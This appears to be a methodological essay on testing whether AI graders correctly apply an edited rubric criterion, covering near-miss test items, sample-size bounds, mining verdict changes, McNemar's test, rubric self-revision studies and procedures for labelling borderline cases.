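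Random damage is an easier way to create difficult responses. *RubricRobustness*, by Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, damaged responses from HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant ones. Reversing sentences lowered scores sharply. The slope of the score against the share of damaged sentences was about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect. Reducing the score by even 25% often required changes to more than 35% of the sentences.

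*RubricRobustness* presents this tolerance of filler as a blind spot in automatic graders, but the cause may be the rubric. If no criterion penalises irrelevant text, a grader is correct to ignore it. Adding a paragraph about football to a response doesn't change whether the response advises seeing a doctor, so the padded response is a control case for that criterion. A random deletion changes the correct verdict only if it removes the advice.

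*RubricAtlas* (2026) tested targeted deletion with two AI graders on 30 research reports written by AI agents, removing every passage that answered one particular question. The average score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one grader and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores on questions that shared none of the deleted passages changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the graders scored the same report twice. But the target score didn't fall for seven of the 27 questions with the first grader and five with the second. The average can therefore fall sharply even when a grader misses a substantial minority of the changes.

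### Selecting items that defeat one model

A tester can make a set even harder by keeping only the items that a model gets wrong. Zeng, Yu and colleagues did this for LLMBar, an early test of AI graders, in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). Each of its 419 items has an instruction and two responses, one that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. In the 319 adversarial items, the failing response usually looks better, for example because its tone is more polished.

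For the largest group of adversarial items, Zeng and colleagues found a second instruction similar to the first. A weaker model answered the first instruction, while the failing response answered the second and usually came from a stronger model. Four ChatGPT-based graders then compared each pair of responses in both orders, and the researchers discarded the pair if most of the eight verdicts were right. They checked and corrected the remaining items by hand. Experts agreed on 94% of the labels in a sample.

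GPT-4 with a simple prompt was right on 93.5% of the ordinary items and 73.1% of the adversarial ones, and better prompts raised its adversarial score to about 83%. Graders based on ChatGPT did worse than chance on the adversarial items. These models are obsolete, but the design still shows how item selection can lower a grader's score. Zeng and colleagues had kept the items that ChatGPT got wrong, which partly explains its low score. They also warn that GPT-4 may have had an advantage on the 47 items where it wrote the bad response.

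Selecting test items that one grader got wrong distorts a comparison between graders. Suppose two graders each judge 80% of 200 items correctly, with independent errors, and a tester keeps the 40 items that the first grader got wrong. On those items, the first grader scores 0% and the second about 80%, although they are equally accurate overall. Keeping the items that the second grader got wrong would reverse the result. Circular acceptance makes the opposite selection, keeping only the items that the grader gets right.

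In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to remove the items that were easy for it from four datasets, then tested all the models on what remained. Filtering with a stronger model left harder items. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80–90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filtering model, and filtering lowered that model's score the most. Filtering also kept a disproportionate number of items on which human annotators disagreed, so a comparison of models could depend on the most disputed labels.

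Adversarial test sets can still be useful, and Phang and colleagues don't claim otherwise. A tester who edits a criterion usually wants to know whether one grader follows the edit, not how several graders rank. If the correct verdict is certain, a wrong verdict is an error however the tester found the item. Adversarially selected items can therefore prove that an error exists, but they can't show how common it is or which grader is better.

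Selected items can also exaggerate improvement over time. Suppose 10 of the 40 errors were slips on items that the grader usually judges correctly. If the grader gets those 10 right on the next run, its score rises from 0% to 25% without any change to the grader or the criterion. To measure an error rate or compare graders, a tester should choose the situations before running any grader and keep every item whose correct verdict people have confirmed. Items found by searching for errors belong in a separate set.

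### Six near-miss items for the doctor exception

These methods can produce the following six items for the user with the itchy patch. All the responses also explain how to moisturise the skin, and the table shows any advice they give about seeing a doctor in full.

| Item | What the user says | Distinctive part of the response | Old criterion | New criterion | Error the item can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
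| 1 | No doctor has seen the patch | "A doctor would probably call this eczema." | Not met | Not met | Treating any mention of a doctor as a referral |
| 2 | No doctor has seen the patch | "Since your doctor has diagnosed eczema, keep moisturising." | Not met | Not met | Taking the exception from the response instead of the user |
| 3 | A doctor will see the patch on Friday | Skin care until then | Not met | Not met | Treating an appointment as an assessment |
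| 4 | No doctor has seen the patch | Two blunt lines ending "See a doctor." | Met | Met | Failing a poor response that meets the criterion |
| 5 | A doctor diagnosed eczema on Monday | Two blunt lines without a referral | Not met | Met | Ignoring the exception because the response is poor |
| 6 | A doctor diagnosed eczema on Monday | "You don't need to go back to the doctor yet." | Not met | Met | Treating advice against another visit as a failure |

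Items 5 and 6 are affected cases, and the other four are controls. Item 1 is an edited version of a response that meets the criterion. Items 4 and 5 come from asking for the weakest response that passes the new version. Item 2 gives one user a response written for another, a technique adapted from Zeng and colleagues. The response needs no artificial edit, and the item tests whether the grader checks what the user said.

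Item 6 is correct under the new criterion as written, because the exception removes the requirement entirely. If clinicians think such advice could be harmful, the rubric needs a separate penalty for it. Writing near misses can reveal such gaps in the edit before any grader runs.

Each item should have a partner on the other side of the boundary, as in a contrast set. The partner for item 1 is "A doctor should check whether this is eczema", which meets both versions of the criterion. The partner for item 2 uses the same response but pairs it with the user whose doctor did diagnose eczema, so the new verdict becomes "met".

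### How many items a test needs

A few items are often enough to reveal a common error. If a grader misjudges 20% of near misses, six independent items have a 74% chance of catching at least one mistake. Showing that errors are rare takes many more items.

If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of seeing no errors on $n$ independent items is $(1-e)^n$. With a 5% error rate and 59 items, that chance is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no errors on 59 items can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

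| Error rate to rule out | Items needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

Ruling out a 5% error rate takes 59 items if the grader makes no errors, 93 if it makes one, and 124 if it makes two. The tester should fix the number of items in advance, because adding more until the result looks acceptable invalidates the calculation. Missed changes and unintended changes need separate bounds, so ruling out a 5% rate for both takes at least 59 affected cases and 59 controls.

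The calculation assumes independent items, so it doesn't hold for items written from one template. Suppose a tester writes 10 versions of each of the six items by replacing the itchy patch with a cough, a sore knee and so on. If the grader always treats the 10 versions of an item alike, the 60 items provide only six independent results. Six results without an error rule out only error rates above about 39%.

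Real templates usually fall somewhere between these extremes. A common approximation for the effective number of independent items is the total number of items divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. With 10 items per template and a correlation of 0.5, 60 items provide about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the bound is about 24%. Sixty different templates with one item each would be far more informative than six with 10 each, though they take longer to write. The two members of a pair also share most of their text, so counting each pair as one item is safer.

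Even a set of independent items supports a bound only for near misses like those in the set. Ordinary responses are usually easier, and a situation the tester never considered may be harder. Grading each of the 59 items five times still counts as 59 items, not 295.

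## Finding the cases where the old and the new grader disagree

Contrast sets and near misses cover only situations that somebody thought of. To find others, a tester can run the grader over a large pool of unlabelled cases, once with the old criterion and once with the new one, and have experts examine the cases where the verdict changed. Here, the "old grader" and the "new grader" are the same model given different versions of the criterion.

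Researchers have long used disagreement between models to decide which examples people should label. *Minimizing Manual Annotation Cost In Supervised Training From Corpora* (1996) drew two versions of a model at random and sent an example to annotators if the two classified it differently. *When Models Disagree* (2026) applies the idea to different models reading the same public comments.

### Why a fixed criterion needs few labels

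*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that tests whether a new model is good enough to replace the current one. People have to label only the items on which the two models differ. Let $N$ be the number of items, $b$ the number that only the new model gets right, and $c$ the number that only the old model gets right. The difference in accuracy is

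$$A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{old}} = \frac{b-c}{N}$$

When two models agree on an item, they are both right or both wrong, so labelling that item doesn't help show which model is more accurate. In one example, the models disagree on 10% of items, and 2,188 labels are enough to compare them. Labelling every item would take about ten times as many.

The system assumes that the data distribution stays the same. The paper lists concept shift, where the correct answer for the same input changes, as a limitation, and editing a criterion is a deliberate concept shift. If each grader should follow its own version of the criterion, the cases that cancel out differ between affected cases and controls.

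| Type of case | Verdict changes | Verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Control | One grader is right, the other wrong | Both right or both wrong |
| Affected | Both right or both wrong | One grader is right, the other wrong |

For affected cases, agreement between the old and new graders therefore reveals an error. A tester who labels only the cases where the graders disagree skips the bottom-right cell, which contains every missed change.

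The tester could instead judge both graders by the new criterion. The formula then applies again, but a missed change counts as an error for both graders, so it cancels out. The result shows whether the new verdicts are better than the old ones, but not how many affected cases the new grader missed.

### Dropping changes that run-to-run variation explains

If the tester compares new verdicts with last month's logs, some disagreements may arise because the provider has changed the model since then. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that an upgrade within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. The tester should fix the model version and alternate runs of the two criteria. Regrading a small fixed set on a schedule also helps detect model changes. In that study, regrading 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

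Run-to-run variation matters more when looking for individual disagreements than when comparing average scores, because it doesn't average out in a single case. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), GPT-4.1 regraded HealthBench answers on another day, and individual comparisons changed while the overall results hardly did. The search should also compare the graders' verdicts on the edited criterion instead of their overall results. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of research agents, warns that when a submission must pass every relevant rubric item, one item rated differently can change the outcome.

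Verdicts vary between runs much more on some rubrics than on others. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict in all five runs on 99.2% of 510 rubric judgments. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) found that 2% of items varied over five runs when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written the rubric, and 9% when the smaller Qwen3-32B had. A criterion's wording can therefore affect how stable its verdicts are. Because an edit might make them less stable, the tester should measure the variation under both the old and new versions.

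It also matters how the variation is spread across cases. The 7.3% rate from the Japanese study is an average over all cases. It could mean that every case is slightly unstable, with each run differing from the grader's usual answer about 3.8% of the time. It could also mean that runs differ from the usual answer 40% of the time in 15% of cases and never in the rest. The table gives the expected number of false changes among 50,000 cases under each assumption, with five runs per version.

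| When to count a change | False changes, variation spread evenly | False changes, variation concentrated | Real changes kept, variation spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority verdicts differ | 52 | 3,300 | 99.9% |
| At least four of five runs agree under each version, on opposite verdicts | 1 | 450 | 97% |
| All five runs agree under each version, on opposite verdicts | 0 | 12 | 68% |

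The evidence suggests that variation between runs is concentrated in certain cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, many of the 29 questions got the same verdict every time, while others came close to a coin toss. Rao and Callison-Burch ran Jev, a model that returns the probability that a criterion is met, five times on the chemistry students' answers. About 3% of verdicts changed, all where the average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. A majority vote would therefore leave many false changes between the old and new grader, so a stricter rule is better.

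A strict rule also removes real changes on close calls, which are common near a boundary. The tester can put unstable cases in a separate group and read a sample instead of discarding them. To check how many false changes get through, the tester can run the old criterion ten times, split the runs into two sets of five, and compare the sets using the same rule. Any change the rule finds is false because both sets used the same criterion.

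None of this removes errors that the grader makes consistently. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that averaging repeated calls made a score more stable but no more accurate. The remaining changes still need expert labels.

### Grouping the changes and labelling them

The easiest way to start grouping the disagreements is by the direction of the change. Under the doctor exception, a change from "met" to "not met" is an error unless the old verdict was already wrong, so a reviewer only has to check whether the response advised seeing a doctor.

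Changes from "not met" to "met" need more care. The tester can group them by what the user said about medical contact, for example:

- a doctor has assessed this problem
- a doctor has assessed a different problem
- an appointment is coming up
- a pharmacist or relative has looked at it
- the user doesn't mention anyone

A large group in any row but the first probably reflects a single misreading. Experts can label a sample from each large group and every case in the small ones. A language model can sort the cases, but someone should check samples of its sorting, because the model may misread the same sentences that the grader does.

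The experts should apply the new criterion without seeing either grader's verdict. Chen and colleagues used this kind of blinding with their annotators, who didn't know which of two sentences had been edited or what any model had answered. Including some cases on which the two graders agree keeps the experts from assuming that every case is disputed. The experts should also label each case under the old criterion, to separate the effects of the exception from corrections of old mistakes.

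### A pool of 50,000 cases

Suppose a pool has 50,000 cases, of which 200 are affected, at the 0.4% rate used earlier. Suppose also that the old grader judged every case correctly. After filtering, the new grader's verdict differs from the old grader's on 120 of the affected cases and on 747 (1.5%) of the other 49,800.

| Type of case | Verdict changed | Verdict unchanged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
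| Affected | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Control | 747 | 49,053 | 49,800 |
| Total | 867 | 49,133 | 50,000 |

Only 120 of the 867 changes (14%) are intended, and the other 747 are damage. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that the edit had worked. Labelling a random sample of 200 changes would estimate the intended share to within about four percentage points. By contrast, a random sample of 300 from the whole pool would contain, on average, between four and five unintended changes and fewer than one intended change.

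When an edit affects few cases, even a low rate of unintended changes can outweigh its benefit. Even if the grader had followed the edit on all 200 affected cases, its verdicts would have improved overall only if it changed fewer than 200 of the controls, about 0.4%.

Running each version five times on the whole pool would take 500,000 calls. Running each version once and repeating only the cases whose grade changed would take about 135,000. However, that first pass would miss about 7% of the real changes, and a larger share among borderline cases.

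The 80 missed changes are much harder to find because they are among the 49,133 cases where the graders agree. An audit of 500 of those cases would find 0.8 missed changes on average, with a 44% chance of finding none. You would need to label 1,839 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

The list of changed verdicts also doesn't show how many affected cases the grader missed. It could contain the same 120 intended changes whether the pool had 120 affected cases or 2,000.

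A tester who knows which cases the edit should affect can search only those. Here, they are the cases where the old verdict was "not met" and the user mentions an earlier assessment. Suppose a filter finds all 80 missed changes along with 400 irrelevant cases, such as users whose doctor assessed something else. An audit of 100 of these 480 cases would find about 17 missed changes. But a filter that looks for words like "doctor" will overlook users who mention an assessment indirectly, and the grader may overlook the same users.

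Mining is therefore best for finding unintended changes, including kinds nobody anticipated, while constructed pairs are best for finding missed changes. If the constructed cases are about as hard as real ones, a grader that misses 40% of affected cases would fail about 20 of 50 constructed cases.

### McNemar's test on the changed verdicts

Once experts have labelled the changes, McNemar's test can assess whether the new verdicts are better than the old ones by more than chance would explain. It uses only the changed verdicts. Let $b$ be the number that are right under the new criterion and $c$ the number that are wrong. If the edit had made the verdicts neither better nor worse overall, each change would be equally likely to be right or wrong, like a coin toss. With $n = b + c$ changes that are not evenly split, the exact two-sided test gives

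$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

For example, suppose 20 verdicts changed, 15 to the right answer and five to the wrong one. If the edit made no overall difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 tosses, 21,700 (2.07%) have five heads or fewer. Doubling that to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.041, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time.

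With five changes or fewer, the exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if every change is right. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, describe exact methods as overly conservative and found that a "mid-p" version performed well. The mid-p version counts only half the probability of the observed result, which lowers the p-value in the example to about 0.027.

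A low p-value doesn't prove that the grader has learned the exception. The test ignores cases where the grade should have changed but didn't, so a 15 to 5 split gives the same p-value whether the pool contained 15 affected cases or 500. The test also treats all errors alike, although wrongly dropping a referral may do more harm than wrongly requiring one. The changes must be independent, so 20 versions of one conversation don't count as 20 results. The tester must also label either every change or a random sample of them, since labeling only the groups that look interesting would bias the split.

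### What happens when a model revises its own rubric

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied edits that a language model made without expert labels. The main task used 12 synthetic cloud-computing environments. An agent inspects each environment and writes a report on its security problems, and an AI grader answers yes/no checks about the report. A report passes only if every answer is yes. The researchers planted the problems, so they knew which of the 108 reports were correct (36) and which were flawed (72).

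Twelve of the flawed reports are "unplanned misses", one per environment. To make one, the researchers took a correct report and added a line to the inventory that the grader compares it with. In one environment, the line described access keys that nobody had replaced for 400 days. The unchanged report now omitted a real problem, so it should fail. The people and models that wrote or revised the rubrics never saw the added lines, so these reports test whether a rubric catches omissions that its author didn't foresee.

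The rubrics' content mattered far more than the choice of grader. On an earlier set of reports, 96–98% of correct reports passed hand-written checks, while 2–8% passed checks that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for the same environments. Pass rates differed by only a few points across three Claude graders. Opus's checks required things the task didn't, such as advice on fixing each problem.

Overall accuracy can hide this failure. One rubric that Opus generated passed 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. If a share $f$ of the test set is flawed, accuracy is

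$$A = f \times 0.986 + (1-f) \times 0.056$$

The rubric rejects almost everything, so its accuracy is 89% on a set where 90% of the reports are flawed, but 52%, barely better than chance, on a balanced set. The hand-written rubric passed 97.2% of correct reports and caught 83.3% of flawed ones, so it would score only 85% on the mostly flawed set and look worse. Test sets made up mostly of planted errors have this problem, as would a test of the doctor exception made up mostly of responses that should fail.

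Asgari and colleagues then asked models to revise the rubrics for four rounds, prompting them to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another grader might misread, and flaws that no check would catch. When Opus started with the hand-written rubric, its revisions cut the share of correct reports that passed from 97% to 6% in one series and 11% in another. Claude Haiku 5.5's revisions of that rubric also cut the share to 6%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's cut it to 64%. With Sonnet's revisions, 12 correct reports newly failed and none newly passed (exact McNemar test, p = 0.0005).

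A second starting rubric failed in the opposite direction. Opus had revised its generated rubric once after seeing 36 labelled reports, adding a check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. The rubric then caught all 12 unplanned misses. When Opus reviewed the rubric again without labels, it deleted this check in nearly every environment, in one case calling it "vague". The catch rate on unplanned misses fell to 25% in one series and 8% in another. Sonnet replaced the open-ended check with a list of the weaknesses it expected. Haiku kept the check but sometimes wrote the answer into it.

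The revised rubrics still caught every planted flaw that the starting version had caught, so a test set of only those flaws would have shown no loss. A random sample can likewise miss the effect of a narrow edit.

Tests that the model wrote for itself didn't detect the excessive strictness either. In a separate experiment, Opus wrote reports with intended verdicts and revised its generated rubric whenever the grader disagreed with them. The grader agreed on 71 or 72 of 72 test reports in every round, but the rubric still passed only 5.6% of the correct reports. Opus had included advice on fixes in the reports it meant to pass, so the tests shared the rubric's mistaken standard. One revision based on the 36 labelled reports raised that rate to 81–83%.

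Self-review also made results worse on data labelled by people. On RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer stays faithful to its source, a rubric revised from human labels passed 71.4% of faithful answers, and one round of self-review cut this to 46.4%. Self-review did much less harm when the model could only delete or merge checks. It then caused no loss on the cloud reports and little on RAGTruth, but on SummEdits, a set of conversation summaries, the share of accurate summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 70.6%.

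### Credit and blame for each check

To find out which checks were responsible, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Here the players are the checks, and the result is the rubric failing a report. If you add the checks to an empty rubric in random order, the check that first makes the report fail gets the credit. A check's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

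Calculating this usually means considering every subset of players. When one "no" is enough to fail a report, there is a simple formula. Let $F_i$ be the set of checks that report $i$ fails. Each of them is equally likely to come first, so the value of check $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \begin{cases} 1/|F_i| & \text{if } j \in F_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Adding these values over the flawed reports gives the check's credit for catching flaws, and adding them over the correct reports gives its blame for false failures. A check has a unique catch if it is the only one that fails a flawed report, so deleting the check would let that report pass.

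One hand-written check requires that the report not claim storage exposures that don't exist. In the storage environment, two reports with an invented exposure failed only this check, so it got two points of credit and two unique catches. A report that placed a real exposure on the wrong storage account failed this check and three others, so each of the four got another quarter of a point. After Opus revised the rubric for four rounds, all three correct reports for this environment failed the same three checks, so each of those checks got one point of blame.

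Across 12 series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks, of which 78 had a unique catch and only two carried any blame. Self-review was therefore removing useful checks and keeping or adding harmful ones. The count of two is low partly because the hand-written rubric had almost no blame to remove at the start. But Opus's fourth revision of that rubric wrongly failed 34 of the 36 correct reports, and the checks responsible were still in it.

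If two checks catch the same report, deleting either one may be safe, but deleting both lets the report pass, so the tester must recalculate the values after every change. A check with no credit may still be useful, because the labelled reports may not contain the flaw it guards against.

The formula also depends on the rule that one "no" fails the report. In a HealthBench rubric, the points add up, so each criterion contributes its own points. Changing the rule can matter more than changing the wording. Allowing one "no" raised the generated rubric's pass rate on correct reports from 5.6% to 69.4%.

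There was little sign that editing one check changed the grader's answers to the others, even though it answered them all together. Putting a check in a longer or shorter list changed 2.1–3.5% of answers, compared with 0–3.2% between runs of the same rubric. A tester whose grader sees several criteria at once should still include the unedited criteria when counting unintended changes.

### Gates for rubric revisions

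Software teams often require a code change to pass automatic tests before they accept it. Asgari and colleagues tried four such gates for rubric revisions:

- The regression gate rejects a whole revision if the rubric gets noticeably worse on a set of labelled reports.
- The provenance gate prevents changes to checks that came from people or from human labels, and blocks new checks that fail more than half of all reports.
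- The Shapley gate blocks the deletion of a check with a unique catch, the addition of a check with any blame, and rewrites that cause similar harm.
- The combined gate applies the Shapley rules and also protects checks that came from people or labels.

The researchers used ten series of revisions, five from each starting rubric, and measured the results on eight environments that the regression gate's labels didn't cover.

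| Gate | Correct reports passed, starting from the hand-written rubric | Unplanned misses caught, starting from the label-based rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rubric | 95.8% | 100% |
| Regression | 95.8%, but 70.8% in one series | 100% |
| Provenance | 83.3% in Haiku's series | 100% |
| Shapley | 83.3–100% | 25–50% |
| Combined | 91.7–95.8% | 100% |

The combined gate kept nine of the ten series within five points of their starting quality. In the exception, Sonnet rewrote a protected check so heavily that the software treated it as a new one, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3%.

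This is weaker evidence for the gate than it seems, because rejecting every revision would also keep a rubric at its starting quality. The regression gate rejected every revision in nine of the ten series. Most of the revisions were harmful, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a gate accepts good ones. In one RAGTruth series, the Shapley gate accepted revisions that let the rubric pass 85.7% of faithful answers, up from 71.4%, and catch slightly more unfaithful ones. The combined gate blocked that improvement because it protected all ten original checks.

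Other limitations are the small number of reports and the use of Claude models for all grading and revising. The three Claude graders agreed on at least 97% of individual answers, but graders from other companies might agree less often.

The gates also depend on the correct verdicts staying the same, but a deliberate edit changes some of them. The provenance gate would reject the doctor exception because it changes a criterion that a person wrote. The regression gate could reject it because the labelled set would still give "not met" as the correct verdict for the eczema user, so a grader that correctly applied the exception would be marked wrong. Someone has to relabel the affected cases under the new criterion before running the regression gate.

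If the labelled set contains no affected cases, the regression gate would accept the edit even if the grader ignored it. The gate's one failure on the cloud reports was similar. It accepted a revision by Sonnet because no verdicts changed in the four labelled environments, but in the other eight the share of correct reports that passed fell from 95.8% to 70.8%. The Shapley gate lost unplanned misses because each environment had only one labelled example, which the researchers held out when scoring it. They recommend at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw per environment. For the doctor exception, this means adding constructed affected cases to the labelled set.

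## Deciding the correct verdict on a borderline case

Adding affected cases to a labelled set only helps if their labels are correct, and near a boundary qualified people may disagree about the label. Nobody would dispute that the exception applies when a doctor diagnosed the user's eczema on Monday. But suppose the user writes one of these sentences instead, and the response again explains skin care without advising the user to see a doctor:

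- "A nurse looked at it on Monday and said it's eczema."
- "A doctor told me it was eczema two years ago, and now it's back."

The new criterion waives the requirement "if the user says a doctor has already assessed the problem". For the first user, a literal reading gives "not met", but a clinician might choose "met" because nurses often diagnose eczema. For the second user, a literal reading doesn't settle the verdict, because "the problem" could mean the eczema, which a doctor has assessed, or the current flare-up, which no doctor has seen.

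### Whether the grader, the expert or the text is at fault

If the grader and the expert disagree on a borderline case, the tester shouldn't assume the grader is wrong. The expert may be applying a rule that isn't in the criterion, or the criterion may have two reasonable readings.

Sometimes the grader is clearly wrong. *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim's study of disagreement among graders, gives an example. One HealthBench criterion fails any response that asks the user follow-up questions. In their test item, the user's message contained all the necessary information, and the response consisted only of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the response should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna made the same error without giving a reason. The graders were at fault because the criterion states which output to give when a step fails, although Han and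 Kim call this an ambiguity in the clause.

Other results suggest that experts sometimes follow unwritten conventions. In their comparison of AI graders with human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch looked at 12 HealthBench verdicts on which Jev was confidently wrong. Three other graders repeated its answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with the 10 expected if their errors were independent. Yet the physicians had been unanimous on 11 of the 12. On essays by English learners, human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while none of the four AI graders put more than 4.2% there.

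The human raters may have followed conventions that the graders' criteria left out. Rao and Callison-Burch present this explanation as exploratory because they inferred the conventions from the errors. Similar training could also make graders err alike. Given the same criteria as the other graders, another model, Perplexity's Decider, matched the essay labels about as often as the human raters matched each other. The researchers suggest giving the criteria to untrained human readers. If those readers side with the graders, the experts are probably using knowledge that the criteria leave out.

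*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) is a study of citations in which the main problem was the criterion's wording. Six models judged whether each source was relevant to a claim and whether it supported the claim. They split on 378 of 1,248 verdicts, and 263 of those splits concerned relevance. Most often, the source covered the right topic but the claim was false. For example, one claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. The textbook is relevant but doesn't support the claim. The relevance criterion had no instruction to ignore accuracy, so some graders probably marked sources like this one as irrelevant.

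A human reviewer decided the cases where the models disagreed. On the relevance criterion, individual models matched the reviewer's decisions between 38% and 85% of the time. A reviewer who read the criterion differently could have produced a different ranking of the models.

### Rewriting disputed clauses without human labels

If several graders split on a clause, one option is to have a model rewrite it until they agree. Han and Kim tested this with five graders from three companies, on news summaries (SummEval), HealthBench responses and chatbot replies (USR). They broke the rubrics into 75 clauses and had each grader judge a development set clause by clause. They then picked the clauses with the most disagreement, taking at most half of the clauses for each quality and never more than five.

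Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each chosen clause once. It received the items the graders had disagreed on and the reasons they gave, but no human labels. Where possible, the new clause included examples that all five graders had passed or failed.

Han and Kim measured agreement among graders with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement but works with any number of graders and with rating scales. Before the evaluation, they decided to count a change in alpha as an effect only if it was at least 0.05 and its confidence interval excluded zero.

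| Dataset | Change in alpha from the original rubric | Difference in alpha from the control | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| USR | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

(Each dataset has its own measure of agreement with people, so the last column isn't comparable between rows.)

Only SummEval met the criterion for an effect. The graders agreed more with each other on SummEval, but their agreement with the experts did not detectably change. The drop on HealthBench was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The HealthBench result is also diluted, because the five edited criteria applied to only 120 of the 799 items.

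For the control rubric, the same model rewrote an equal number of clauses drawn at random from those not chosen, using the same editing prompt and the same rule for adding examples. This control helps separate the effect of targeting disputed clauses on SummEval from the effects of rewriting in general, such as adding examples. Alpha was 0.577 with the original rubric, 0.572 with the control and 0.646 after the disputed clauses were rewritten. For an edit to a single criterion, an equivalent rewrite provides a similar comparison.

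Rewriting a criterion can make graders agree on the wrong answer. Suppose three graders answer "not met" for the user who saw a nurse and two answer "met", so four of the 10 possible pairs of graders agree. If the editor adds "only a doctor's assessment counts", all five graders may answer "not met", and all 10 pairs would then agree. Alpha would be the same whatever the criterion's author meant, but the number of correct verdicts would rise from three to five if the author meant doctors only and fall from two to zero if the author meant to include nurses.

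On all three datasets, the graders agreed with people slightly less after edits to the disputed clauses than after edits to the random ones, though none of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. The results don't rule out a small improvement over the original rubric. Three of the five graders also came from the same model family as the editor. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

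### What graders do when the text leaves a choice

Long documents leave more room for different readings. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three AI graders to label 5,000 responses "compliant", "non-compliant" or "ambiguous" under OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 48.1% of the responses non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%.

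Pairs of graders agreed on 68–77% of responses. With those flag rates, chance alone would produce about 52% agreement, so Fleiss's kappa was only 0.42. The researchers report that most disagreements came from different interpretations, not oversights, though they don't give a count. They illustrate this with three disputes:

- A parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the response because it contained no falsehoods, but Claude considered the omissions a failure of accuracy.
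- A user asked how a bank assesses loan risk, and the response gave a simplified example. Claude accepted it as educational, but o3 wanted a disclaimer about financial advice.
- A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the response refused. Gemini thought the refusal served the user's interests, while Claude thought the user was entitled to have the text transformed.

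Claude was the stricter grader in the first dispute and o3 in the second, so correcting for each grader's general strictness wouldn't have resolved the disagreements. The graders are now old. The researchers also wrote the scenarios to bring two values into conflict, so ordinary responses judged against one short criterion should cause fewer disputes. But graders can still disagree about whether leaving something out counts as inaccuracy, even in a single sentence.

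Graders often return a definite verdict even if the rubric doesn't determine one. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a test called TradeoffBench from pairs of answers to simple tasks. In some pairs, each answer passes a criterion that the other fails; for example, one is complete and the other concise. If the rubric doesn't rank the two criteria, neither answer wins.

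GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 such pairs in both orders. When the prompt told it to answer "underdetermined" in these situations, it never picked a winner. When the prompt left the trade-off open, it picked one in 176 of 400 judgments (44%), and in 119 of those it didn't mention the assumption its choice required. The two prompts also asked for different output formats, so the instruction may not explain the entire difference. Six open models without reasoning picked a winner in 9–81% of conflicts, even though the prompt gave them each answer's results on the criteria and forbade them to weigh one criterion against another.

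TradeoffBench tests comparisons across several criteria, so its rates don't apply to a single criterion. But a grader that must answer true or false, as in HealthBench's prompt, has no way to report that the criterion is ambiguous. Its verdict on the user whose eczema came back after two years will look as definite as any other. In 29% of the splits in the citation study, at least one grader gave half marks although the rubric called for pass or fail.

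### A labelling procedure

These problems suggest a procedure for labelling the boundary cases, ideally with at least two experts:

1. The experts label every item again under the new text.
2. They work without seeing the graders' verdicts or each other's.
3. For each verdict, they record the deciding words in the conversation or response, and the words of the criterion that they applied.
4. They choose between "met", "not met" and "the text does not settle this". If they choose the last, they write down both readings and the verdict that each would give.
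5. The tester sends the unsettled items to the criterion's author, along with any on which the experts disagreed about what the criterion means. The author chooses a reading and changes the text.

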